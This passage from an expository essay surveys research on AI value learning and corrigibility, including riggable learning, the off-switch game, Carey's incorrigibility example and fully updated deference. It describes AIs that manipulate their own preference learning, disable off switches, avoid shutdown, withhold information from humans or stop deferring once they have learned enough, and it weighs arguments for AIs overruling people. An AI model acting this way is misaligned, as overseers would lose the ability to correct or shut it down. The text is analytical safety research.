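$$v-E[v]+E[u]$$

where $E[v]$ is what it expects to achieve under $v$, and $E[u]$ is what it would expect to achieve under $u$ if a very unlikely fault had blocked the switch. If it expects 10 from $u$ and 4 from $v$, the switch adds 6, so it expects 10 either way and has no reason to resist the change or bring it about.

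An indifferent assistant would have no reason to ask the leading question about pizza, but no reason to ask the neutral one either. It would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain according to its present values. It might not maintain the mechanism for changing its values, and it could build other agents that lack one.

### Choosing which parent to ask

In their 2020 paper, Armstrong and colleagues gave general definitions of learning that an agent can steer. They treat a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function a probability after each complete history. Averaging the reward functions with those probabilities gives an expected reward function for each history:

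$$e(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

The process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy never changes the average of $e(h)$ over the histories that might follow. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can push its learning in a direction it prefers.

A stronger property is that the reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, which the agent doesn't choose. The process is *uninfluenceable* if

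$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The agent can act to find out which environment it is in, but can't change which one it is. Averaging the right-hand side over possible histories turns $P(\mu\mid h)$ back into the agent's present probability for $\mu$. This average doesn't depend on the policy, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. This is the mathematical form of treating human values as an unknown fact.

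The paper's main example is a child who is choosing between banking and medicine and accepts the first answer a parent gives. If the parents agree but the child doesn't know which career they favor, the right career is a fact that either parent can reveal, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

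If each parent is independently equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the learning is unriggable, because asking either parent gives even odds of each career. But the child can still influence it. In some worlds, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The mother's answer would make banking certain to be right, so banking must be right in every world where she would give that answer. By the same reasoning, medicine must be right in every world where the father would say "doctor". Both can't be true of the same world, so no fact about the world can determine the right career.

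Armstrong and colleagues then put a robot in the child's place, on a small grid. The money is one step north of the robot's starting square, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, the stethoscope gives 1 if medicine is, and every turn subtracts 0.1. A robot that asks neither parent assigns each career a probability of one half.

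They compared this robot with one that takes the right career to be whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her. They judged both robots by that answer.

| What the robot knows | What the ordinary robot does | Its own score | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the comparison robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
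| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is independently equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, with even odds on which career | Asks either one's opinion by going to the father, then obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the robot knows what the mother will say, but its rule doesn't treat banking as certain until she says it. The trip takes five turns instead of one, so the robot wastes 0.4. In the second row, the robot knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither. Until it asks, the money counts as half of 10, which gives $5-0.1=4.9$. In the third row, the robot prefers to ask the father because he is nearer. When he disagrees with the mother, the robot earns nothing of value by her answer and still loses 0.3 for the three turns.

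### Sacrificing every goal at once

A riggable learning process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal it might have. In the version where the child only asks a question, suppose that asking the mother, who will say "banker", has a penalty of 1. The child scores asking her at $10-1=9$ and asking the father, who will say "doctor", at 1, so it asks the mother. But asking the father would be better under either reward, worth 10 instead of 9 under the banking reward and 1 instead of 0 under the medical reward.

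Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this. Suppose one policy is certain to do better than another on every reward function. Each function then has a threshold that the better policy always exceeds and the worse one always falls short of. Because the process is unriggable, the average threshold is the same for both policies. The better policy therefore has the higher score, so the agent won't choose the worse one.

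They also prove a converse. If a process is riggable, designers could swap its reward functions for others, while keeping the structure of the learning the same, and get an agent that makes a certain sacrifice. The proof starts with two actions that lead to different expected reward functions, and then chooses payoffs like these:

| | Payoff for action A | Payoff for action B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function learned after A | 1 | 2 |
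| Reward function learned after B | −1 | 0 |

B scores one point higher than A under either function. But the agent scores each action by the function it would learn from taking that action. A then scores 1 and B scores 0, so the agent chooses A.

Unriggable learning can still go badly. In another of the paper's examples, an agent is about to play chess. A coin flip will decide which side it plays, and by default it wants its own side to win. Before the flip, it can press a switch that makes it want the other side to win. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the learning process is unriggable. The agent presses the switch because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

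The covariance formula explains how this happens. The switch leaves the average reward function unchanged but reverses which reward goes with which side. It also violates Armstrong's stronger condition, because once the coin has come up heads, the chance of wanting white to win depends on whether the agent pressed the switch.

A further theorem shows that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, if the set of possible environments is large enough. However, the counterpart may use strange reward functions. In the paper's counterpart for the parents who answer independently, the reward function in the world where both say "banker" is one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical reward. In a world where they disagree, it is half the banking reward plus half the medical reward.

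The two processes also lead to the same best behaviour, so an uninfluenceable version of the chess agent would still lose on purpose. Defining values as a fact about the environment prevents the agent from influencing them, but designers still have to choose the right fact.

### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a general way to make a learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change it, but if the agent is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own message. They solve this by telling the agent to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing from this about what someone else would have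 written.

Formally, the designers pick a default policy $\pi_0$ and ask what the original learning process would conclude in each environment if the agent followed it:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

On the grid, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother. The comparison robot doesn't have to follow it. If it already knows that she would say "banker", it goes directly to the money.

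This prevents the robot from choosing its teacher, but the researchers chose the mother as its teacher instead. If the default had been to visit the father, the result would have been a different standard and sometimes a different career. The designers also have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the robot to work out what would have happened, which is easy on a grid but much harder with a real family.

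Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it at run time, so preventing rigging also conflicts with correcting the system as it runs. The envelope shows why this conflict is hard to avoid. A message written in a world where the agent was never turned on can't include a correction prompted by the agent's mistakes. The paper leaves open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

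### Would a sensible implementation do this?

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that the robot in an assistance game would also manipulate what it learns. If it could predict and influence people, it could make them confirm that they wanted something easy to provide. Christiano replied in the comments that he doubted anyone had seen an implementation that would behave this way, and he thought it would take a real stretch to write one.

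In the model Christiano had in mind, people's preferences exist before the AI acts and cause what people say. He considered an AI that wrongly assumes people always report their preferences accurately. It would treat an answer it had forced as evidence only if it didn't realise it had caused the answer, and then it would have no reason to force one. He could think of only two ways this kind of manipulation could arise. Designers might directly specify how the AI updates on answers, or they might model preferences as something the AI's actions cause.

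Armstrong answered with a variation on the delivery robot example in which going to the office uses more energy. If the designers define "the user wants home delivery" as "the user says home, if asked", the robot will make the user say "home" if it can. Christiano thought this definition was very odd and that it was far more natural to treat what people say as a result of what they want. Armstrong agreed that this would solve the problem but said it was hard to achieve. He thought most proposals for value learning didn't achieve it, and he was fairly sure that approval-based methods didn't either.

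A commenter called jessicata made the disagreement more precise with an example. An AI thinks there is a 40% chance that someone likes heroin. Giving them heroin is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't. The AI believes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had heroin. Giving heroin then scores $0.4\times5-0.6\times5=-1$, so the AI doesn't give it.

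To get the behaviour that Armstrong feared, jessicata suggested, the AI would need two inconsistent models. One would correctly predict that a person given heroin will say they like it. The other would still treat what the person says as 80% reliable. With the same numbers, hearing "I like it" raises the probability that the person likes heroin to

$$\frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2}\approx73\%$$

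Giving heroin now scores about $+2.3$, so the AI does it. The commenter thought this design looked strange and said nobody had proposed it as a good way to learn values.

Armstrong denied that this was his model. His AI assumes that people always choose rationally, and it correctly predicts that someone forced to take heroin will then want more. The prediction is consistent with the assumption if the person has always had the odd preference of liking heroin when someone forces it on them. Christiano still saw no reason to use one model for predicting people and another for interpreting them, but he also said he was sceptical that anyone could build a good single model.

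Christiano's argument holds for an agent with one joint distribution in which preferences come before its actions. It is less reassuring about systems built from separate parts. If developers train one component to predict what users will say and another to infer what they want, the two may disagree in the way jessicata described. In Armstrong's last example, the AI misreads an addict's behaviour as a preference the person always had. This is a different problem, because the AI isn't steering its own learning. It makes the mistake because it can't separate values from irrationality using behaviour alone.

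### When people's values really change

In the examples so far, people have had a fixed preference that the AI could discover or misreport. But the assistant that shows its user pictures of pizza changes the user's preference. A model that treats preferences as fixed would be inaccurate here, even if the assistant reported every answer honestly.

Designers could tell the AI to serve the preferences people had before it acted. It would then gain nothing by changing them, but it would keep serving preferences that people had outgrown. If it served their later preferences instead, giving someone an addictive drug could count as a success. Designers could also have the AI compare people's values with what those values would have been without its influence.

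Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to turn that last idea into a formula. He wanted an AI to increase the power of its *principal*, the person it works for, without manipulating them. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{empowerment}(\pi)\times\text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)$$

where $V$ stands for the principal's values and $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing. Empowerment is roughly how much the AI increases the principal's ability to get what they value through their own actions. The second factor is 1 if the AI leaves the probabilities of the principal's values exactly as they would have been without it, and falls towards 0 as the two distributions diverge.

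Harms noted that this penalises good influence as well as bad. For example, an AI that talked to its principal about the history of philosophy might help them reach views they would endorse after careful thought, but the formula would count that change against the AI.

Critics pointed out that the formula also stops the AI from protecting people against others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a principal is equally likely to end up with either of two sets of values without interference, but that a propagandist would make the first set 90% likely if the AI did nothing. Suppose also that the similarity factor measures how much the distribution of values after the AI acts overlaps with the distribution if it does nothing. If the AI blocks the propaganda, the overlap is $0.5+0.1=0.6$, so the AI loses 40% of its score, whereas it would lose none by doing nothing.

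Harms agreed, and thought the problem was even worse. The AI couldn't let the principal use a tool the AI had provided, such as a fortress, to keep the propaganda out. In the extreme case, the AI might itself instill the propagandist's values in the principal, because the principal would have ended up with those values if the AI had done nothing.

He suggested making the comparison over a much shorter time. In his version, the AI has a tiny chance of freezing for one minute and otherwise acts normally. The AI would compare the principal's values with what they would be if it froze for that minute. It could now build a fortress to keep out propaganda if the principal asked for one, because the fortress would hardly change the principal's values in a minute.

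But slow manipulation would also look harmless by this measure. An AI that shifted one millionth of the probability each minute would lose only about a millionth of its score each time. In a year, which has 525,600 minutes, it could move more than half of the probability.

Another suggestion was to allow the AI a normal amount of influence for each instruction. If a principal asked to learn philosophy, the AI could have about as much influence as an ordinary lesson has. Harms thought this might work but worried about how the AI would use that influence. If a propagandist offered resources to AIs that brainwashed their principals, an AI might use its permitted influence to do that instead of to teach philosophy.

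Harms has since warned that his formula is critically flawed, and its problems go beyond how it treats changing values. In an interview recorded in October 2025, he told Wilbin that essentially no empirical work had followed his broader proposal to make accepting correction an AI's only goal.

A formula for permissible influence needs an account of how people's values ought to develop, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. Wei Dai raised a related concern in the comments on Armstrong's 2016 post. He expected AI to help most with activities that people understand well in mathematical terms, such as proofs and scientific computing, and to help with moral philosophy much later. People might then have to direct very powerful systems without knowing their values or how to discover them.

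Christiano preferred to treat this as a separate problem from controlling AI. He tentatively thought that philosophical mistakes would do only modest harm over the next "subjective century", and that people wouldn't have to settle such questions before building AI. Dai replied that a version of the assistance game might be enough if people had well-defined values and departed from them in predictable ways, but he worried that some researchers believed people were actually like that.

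## Whether correct scoring makes an AI accept correction

If people aren't sure they have described their values correctly, they need to be able to stop an AI that acts on the description. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The delivery robot accepted correction once it scored its routes properly, but it only had to change its destination. Letting people switch it off is a harder test because, as Stuart Russell has pointed out, a machine that is off can't achieve anything.

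### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch and going ahead. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to permit it or press the switch.

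| Robot's choice | If the human would permit | If the human would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Defer | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

This is an assistance game, so both players receive the same payoff. Suppose, for illustration, that $U$ is $+1$ with probability 0.6 and $-1$ otherwise. Acting at once scores $0.6-0.4=0.2$. If the human always judges correctly, deferring scores $0.6\times1+0.4\times0=0.6$, so the robot defers.

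In general, a human who judges correctly lets the robot collect $U$ when it is positive and 0 when it isn't. The score for deferring is therefore $E[\max(U,0)]$, which can't be lower than $\max(E[U],0)$, the better of the other two scores. This is Good's theorem again, with the human's decision as the observation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the advantage of deferring over the next best option as

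$$\Delta=\min\big\{P(U>0)\,E[U\mid U>0],\;\;P(U<0)\,E[-U\mid U<0]\big\}$$

In the example, deferring scores 0.6 higher than switching off because it lets the benefit through, and 0.4 higher than acting because it prevents the harm. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of these, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is almost sure the action is good should defer, though it gains little.

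The covariance identity shows where the score for deferring comes from. Let $\pi$ be 1 if the human permits the action and 0 if not. Then

$$E[\pi U]=E[\pi]\,E[U]+\mathrm{Cov}(\pi,U)=0.6\times0.2+0.48=0.6$$

The product of the averages, 0.12, is what the robot would get if something unrelated to $U$, such as lightning, switched it off 40% of the time. That is less than the 0.2 it gets by acting, so the robot should protect itself against lightning. The remaining 0.48 is the covariance that arises because the human's decision depends on $U$. A designer who models the human as a random part of the environment leaves out this covariance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot built on such a model never rates deferring above its best other option.

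### When the human makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring scores

$$0.6(1-e)-0.4e=0.6-e$$

It stops beating action at $e=0.4$. The human is still right 60% of the time there, and the covariance is still positive at 0.096. But the human also stops many good actions, and the loss from stopping those cancels the gain from stopping bad ones.

The same calculation works for any distribution. If a *correction* means that the human overrules the robot's best guess, then

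$$\Delta=\mathrm{Cov}(\pi,U)-|E[U]|\times P(\text{correction})$$

With an infallible human, this gives $0.48-0.2\times0.4=0.4$, as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution. The covariance then equals the variance of those beliefs, $\sigma^2$, times the average rate at which the chance of permission rises with $U$. So a robot has more reason to defer if it is less certain about $U$, or if the human's decisions respond more strongly to $U$.

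A simpler rule holds when the possible gain and loss are the same size. Let $p$ be the robot's probability that the action is good, and suppose $p$ is at least one half. Acting scores $2p-1$ and deferring scores $p-e$, so the robot should defer when

$$e<1-p$$

An AI should defer when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. But by the same rule, the better an AI gets at predicting what people want, the more reliable they have to be for it to keep deferring to them.

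Designers could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Suppose the action is good 95% of the time and the human errs 30% of the time. A robot that wrongly believes the action is good only 60% of the time scores acting at 0.2 and deferring at 0.3, so it defers. In fact, acting is worth 0.9 on average and deferring 0.65, so deferring lowers the expected value by 0.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Raising its incentive to defer reduced its usefulness more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain will keep asking and be too inefficient to be useful.

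### Refusals that come from a wrong model

An AI may refuse to defer because it has scored its options incorrectly, or because deferring really is worse. To tell which, we can check whether it would still refuse with accurate probabilities and correctly calculated scores.

Plug-in planning fails this test. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the robot a realistic way to learn what the human wants. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here, the human sends comparisons between recipes, such as a preference for one amount of butter in a risotto over another. The robot uses these to estimate the human's utility function, then introduces a new recipe, keeps the usual one, or lets the human decide.

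| | Robot is uncertain about the human's utility | Robot is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Human always chooses correctly | Deferring is optimal | Deferring is at least as good as the alternatives |
| Human sometimes errs | Depends on the numbers | Deferring is never optimal |

Benavoli and colleagues then simulated 1,000 problems, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that used only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations to the full posterior sometimes deferred, and their decisions were fairly similar. This suggests that a robot can get much of the benefit of uncertainty without calculating its posterior exactly.

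The model assumes that both players know the robot's initial probabilities and that they interact only once. Benavoli and colleagues also treat every decision not to defer as disabling the off switch. This is a strong interpretation, because a robot could try a new recipe without asking and still leave its switch alone. They show that the human has no reason to lie, because both players want the same outcome, but they leave repeated interaction with a human who makes mistakes to future work.

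An AI can also keep track of its uncertainty but be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot whose reward function has a programming error in 10% of cases, with a plus sign where there should be a minus. The robot chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action's value depends on a parameter $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and which only the human knows.

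| | True value | Value according to the faulty robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, $\theta=0$ | 2 | 2 |
| Risky action, $\theta=1$ | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing the human says about $\theta$ can change its choice. If the human orders it to shut down partway through, it continues, because it assigns 0 to obeying and at least 2 to continuing. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and $\theta = 1$. These cases contribute $0.05\times(-50)=-2.5$ to the human's expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2 to the human, so no strategy can make that expected value positive.

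This doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem. Under the theorem, the robot has a positive incentive to defer only if it thinks the action might be harmful, and the faulty robot has ruled that out. Carey notes that wrong initial probabilities could cause the same problem. The robot updates and maximises correctly, but its hypotheses about human values don't include the true one.

Carey's alternative is to hard-code obedience to the off switch. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. A working robot produces a value of 1 and a faulty one produces 0, so the average is $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$. This approach relies on one small piece of code, which is easier to check than a complete set of value hypotheses and their probabilities.

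But hard-coding fails if the robot can avoid giving the human a chance to press the switch. A faulty robot will do this, because it is the only sure way to avoid being switched off. Designers could reward the robot for shutting down, but then a working robot might also shut down to get the reward. Or they could use a form of Armstrong's compensation and make shutting down worth as much to the robot as it expects to get from continuing. In Carey's examples, this works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off, for example by letting it reuse the switch's parts. A hard-coded switch therefore protects people only if the robot can't get around it or has nothing to gain by doing so.

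A robot that misreads people's actions may also leave them unable to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a small structure. Two blocks are already stacked. One possible design, "wide", needs both remaining blocks at the side. Another, "tall", needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

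Suppose, for illustration, that the robot initially gives the wide design a probability of 20%, and that the person wants it. The person places a block at the side. The robot assumes that people build as if they were alone, so someone who wanted the tall design would have done the same half the time. Its posterior for the wide design is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.5}=\frac13$$

The robot therefore puts the last block on top and completes the tall design. If the person had placed a block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that they wanted the tall design and would have added a block at the side. The person has no way to get the wide design.

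More generally, if the robot's initial probability for the wide design is $b$, the person can't raise it above $2b/(1+b)$ with one block. This limit is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. Assuming the person builds more reliably doesn't raise the limit, because placing a block at the side is also a perfectly good move for someone who wants the tall design.

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution, the robot assumes that the person is trying to be understood and knows how the simpler robot would respond, including that it might occasionally make a mistake. Someone who wanted the tall design would do slightly better by starting on top, because the simpler robot would be more likely to place the next block at the side, while someone who wanted the wide design would start at the side. The robot can therefore tell which design the person wants after a single block, even if it was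 initially almost certain of the wrong one.

The paper proves that this method gives the best possible joint result in a class of games called *action-separable*. In these games, a person trying to be understood acts differently for each goal, and signalling a goal doesn't reduce its value. The calculation is also quick, because the number of steps grows in proportion to the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The theorem applies in the limit where both players choose perfectly, and the paper tests it only on the block-building problem. If an action could signal more than one goal, the robot might need several rounds to work out what the person wanted.

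As with the paperclips and staples, this works only if people signal in the way the robot expects. Suppose 80% of people want the tall design, 20% want the wide one, and everyone builds as if they were alone. The simpler robot builds the wrong design for everyone who wants the wide one. The new robot serves those people correctly, but it misreads the half of the tall-design group who start at the side, so it is wrong in $0.8\times0.5=40\%$ of cases. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot still gives people more control, because someone who knows the convention can get either design. But the robot scores its actions correctly only if people are using that convention.

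### Refusals that survive correct scoring

Neth examines a case where the AI models human error accurately but still has a reason not to defer. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, there is a 90% chance that she will approve the hotel, and its average value when she approves is 45. Deferring is then worth $0.9\times45=40.5$.

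Now suppose that her answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$. She might mishear the question, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants. Deferring is worth

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times45-0.1\varepsilon\times5=40.5-41\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2%, the assistant should book the hotel without asking.

At an error rate of 2%, the assistant wouldn't change its plans even if it did ask. If Alice refused, it would be about 84% sure that she didn't want the hotel. But a hotel she dislikes is worth only −5 on average, while one she likes is worth 45. Booking would still be worth about 2.8, so the assistant would overrule her. Neth uses this to distinguish learning from deferring. Promising to obey Alice can make the assistant worse off, but hearing her answer can't, because the assistant can ignore it.

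The 1.2% figure assumes that Alice is equally likely to make small and large mistakes. Suppose instead that she errs only about hotels worth between −10 and 10 to her, and gives the wrong answer about those with probability $r$. Her mistakes then lower the score of deferring by $r$, so the assistant should ask her as long as $r$ is below one half, which allows an overall error rate of up to 10%. People may well find close decisions harder than obvious ones, as the noisily rational model assumes, so deference may be less fragile than Neth's example suggests. But lies and misunderstandings can also affect high-stakes decisions.

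Neth considers the objection that it is too pessimistic to assume more than 1% of answers are misleading. A similar example works for any error rate above zero if the assistant is confident enough that booking is right. Designers also can't easily make an AI ignore the possibility of misleading answers, because it would then do badly at tasks that require an accurate understanding of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

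If the assistant's probabilities are right, Alice does better on average when it books without asking, so one could argue that an AI shouldn't defer in these cases. Neth accepts that the assistant is rational by its own standards. But the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe even if designers couldn't specify human values correctly. If deference depends on the AI's initial probabilities, designers have to get those right instead, which Neth suspects is equally hard. A confident AI with bad probabilities might permanently turn the sky orange as a side effect of stopping climate change, without asking whether people object.

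The AI may also doubt its ability to learn from the answer. Updating probabilities exactly takes too much computation in general, and a physical machine can malfunction, so a sensible AI would assign some probability to updating badly. Neth argues that any such probability, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. In the earlier example with $U=\pm1$, suppose the human is always right but the AI has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what the human says. This lowers the score of deferring only from 0.6 to 0.59. The problem matters most when the AI is nearly certain and expects to gain almost nothing by asking.

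A mechanical off switch would avoid this problem, because the human's decision would take effect without the AI having to interpret it. Neth notes that misleading answers would still be a problem. The AI could also follow a rule other than expected value. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an AI that followed one might refuse to hear an answer in case it was misleading. Neth thinks designers might want such an AI, since many people are cautious in the same way.

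The result can also change if asking is itself a burden to the human. Benavoli and colleagues show that if sending messages reduces the human's utility, a robot that is certain of what the human wants will never defer, even to a human who never errs. An uncertain robot should still defer if it expects to gain enough from the answer.

### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows how good the action would be. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player private information and shows that an AI that scores its options correctly can have a reason not to defer, even to a human who reasons perfectly.

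Their main example is the File Deletion Game. An AI has some code that would delete files from a human's computer. The human knows which operating system the computer has, and the AI knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs below apply if the code runs, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
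| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which kind of code it has. Running the code on version 1.0 is worth −1 on average, so a human with that version refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the human agrees. The expected payoff is $(-1+5)/4=1$.

The AI and the human do best if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This gives $(3-1+5)/4=1.75$. Legacy code sometimes fails, but the damage is small, and asking would have stopped it from running on the computers where it works. When the AI asks, the human can infer that the code is modern and make a better decision.

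The AI refuses to defer here because it can't explain what it knows. If it could tell the human which kind of code it had, the human would permit only compatible code, for an expected payoff of $(3+5)/4=2$. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can share everything it observes, the players can do as well as possible while the AI always defers. The same is true if the AI's observations are only a noisy version of the human's. But if the human's observations add nothing to what the AI knows, the AI never needs to defer.

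Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In another variant of the game, the code is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and the computer is equally likely to have any of three versions.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. Under the best plan, the AI always asks and the human agrees only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is $(3+3)/6=1$.

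Now suppose the human sees the full version number. The human can then safely allow type B code on versions 1.1 and 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, where it would do the most damage. But the same rule is wrong for type A code, because it would stop the code on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 1.1, where it doesn't. The AI therefore runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. The expected payoff rises to $(1-2+3+3+3)/6=4/3$, while always asking would give at most $7/6$. Giving the human more information has raised the expected payoff but made the AI defer half as often.

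Limited communication can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the AI one more possible message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. Each player's best choice depends on what the other will infer, so the extra message can make it better to divide the decisions differently.

The paper also considers a human who infers nothing from being asked by the AI. Giving this human more information can lower the expected payoff for both players. If the AI could choose what the human sees, it might have a reason to withhold information, even though it shares the human's goal.

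These examples show that this can happen, but not how often it would in practice. The paper assumes a single interaction, free feedback and a human who reasons well. In all of its games, the AI also shares the human's goals, so when it acts without permission, it raises the human's expected payoff. But a person whose computer has just run the wrong code may have no way to tell this AI from one with a faulty reward function.

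### When there is nothing left to learn

The off switch gives people less influence if the AI can learn what they want in some other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the AI's only source of information. With other sources, an AI might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

Suppose again that an action is worth $+1$ with probability 0.6 and $-1$ otherwise, and that the human errs 5% of the time. Deferring scores 0.55. If the AI could study the human's past decisions and reduce its own chance of error to 1%, it would score 0.59 by deciding for itself. It would then stick to its own conclusion even if the human disagreed. If the AI can foresee this, it may have a reason to avoid being switched off before it has finished learning.

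The *problem of fully updated deference* is the objection that uncertainty about values makes an AI defer only while it expects to learn something from people that it couldn't find out more reliably by itself. Once it has learned all it can, it plans for the average of the value hypotheses that remain. It then behaves like an AI with a fixed goal and has the same reasons to resist shutdown. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised this objection in response to the approach favoured by Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

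Designers can't easily fix this by making human values impossible to learn. The AI has a reason to defer only if people's behaviour, including pressing the off switch, is evidence of what they want. But if it is, the AI can learn from watching them and eventually stop deferring.

Defenders can reply that an AI that has learned what people want should sometimes overrule their mistakes, as the car with the toddler should. In the numerical example, people get 0.59 instead of 0.55. If the AI's probabilities are correct, its refusal to defer is good for them on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an AI can know someone's values without knowing everything relevant to a decision. If the human knows of a danger that the AI has missed, the AI still has a reason to listen. But that reason would weaken as the AI learned more about the world, and people would need to be able to explain what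 they knew.

The stronger worry is that the AI may finish learning and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would have a reason to ask people about the colour, but no reason to listen when they said they didn't want the paperclips. As in Carey's problem, the truth isn't among the AI's hypotheses.

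One response is to give the AI a much broader set of hypotheses. Carey argues that to be safe in this way, the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values would take far too much computation. Defenders might answer that the AI doesn't need a perfect set from the start, because people can find and correct errors while it still defers to them. This may work for errors that show up early. But like the ticket assistant, the AI may protect a mistaken rule for learning values, and so resist the corrections that matter most.

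Designers could also give the AI a catch-all hypothesis that its understanding of human values is wrong in some way it can't identify. Suppose the AI gives this hypothesis a probability of 2%, and an action is worth −100 if the hypothesis is true and 1 otherwise. Acting then scores $0.98-2=-1.02$. Deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time scores $0.98\times0.95-0.02\times0.05\times100=0.83$, so the AI defers even though it is 98% confident in its understanding.

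However, the designers would have to decide how likely and how harmful such an error might be. The AI would ignore people when it was confident if the hypothesis were too weak, and would keep asking even when people had nothing useful to add if it were too strong. The designers would also have to decide what counts as evidence against the hypothesis. If the AI could rule it out by studying people without their help, it would again eventually stop deferring. But if nothing could count against it, the AI would never come to trust its own plans, however many of them people approved.
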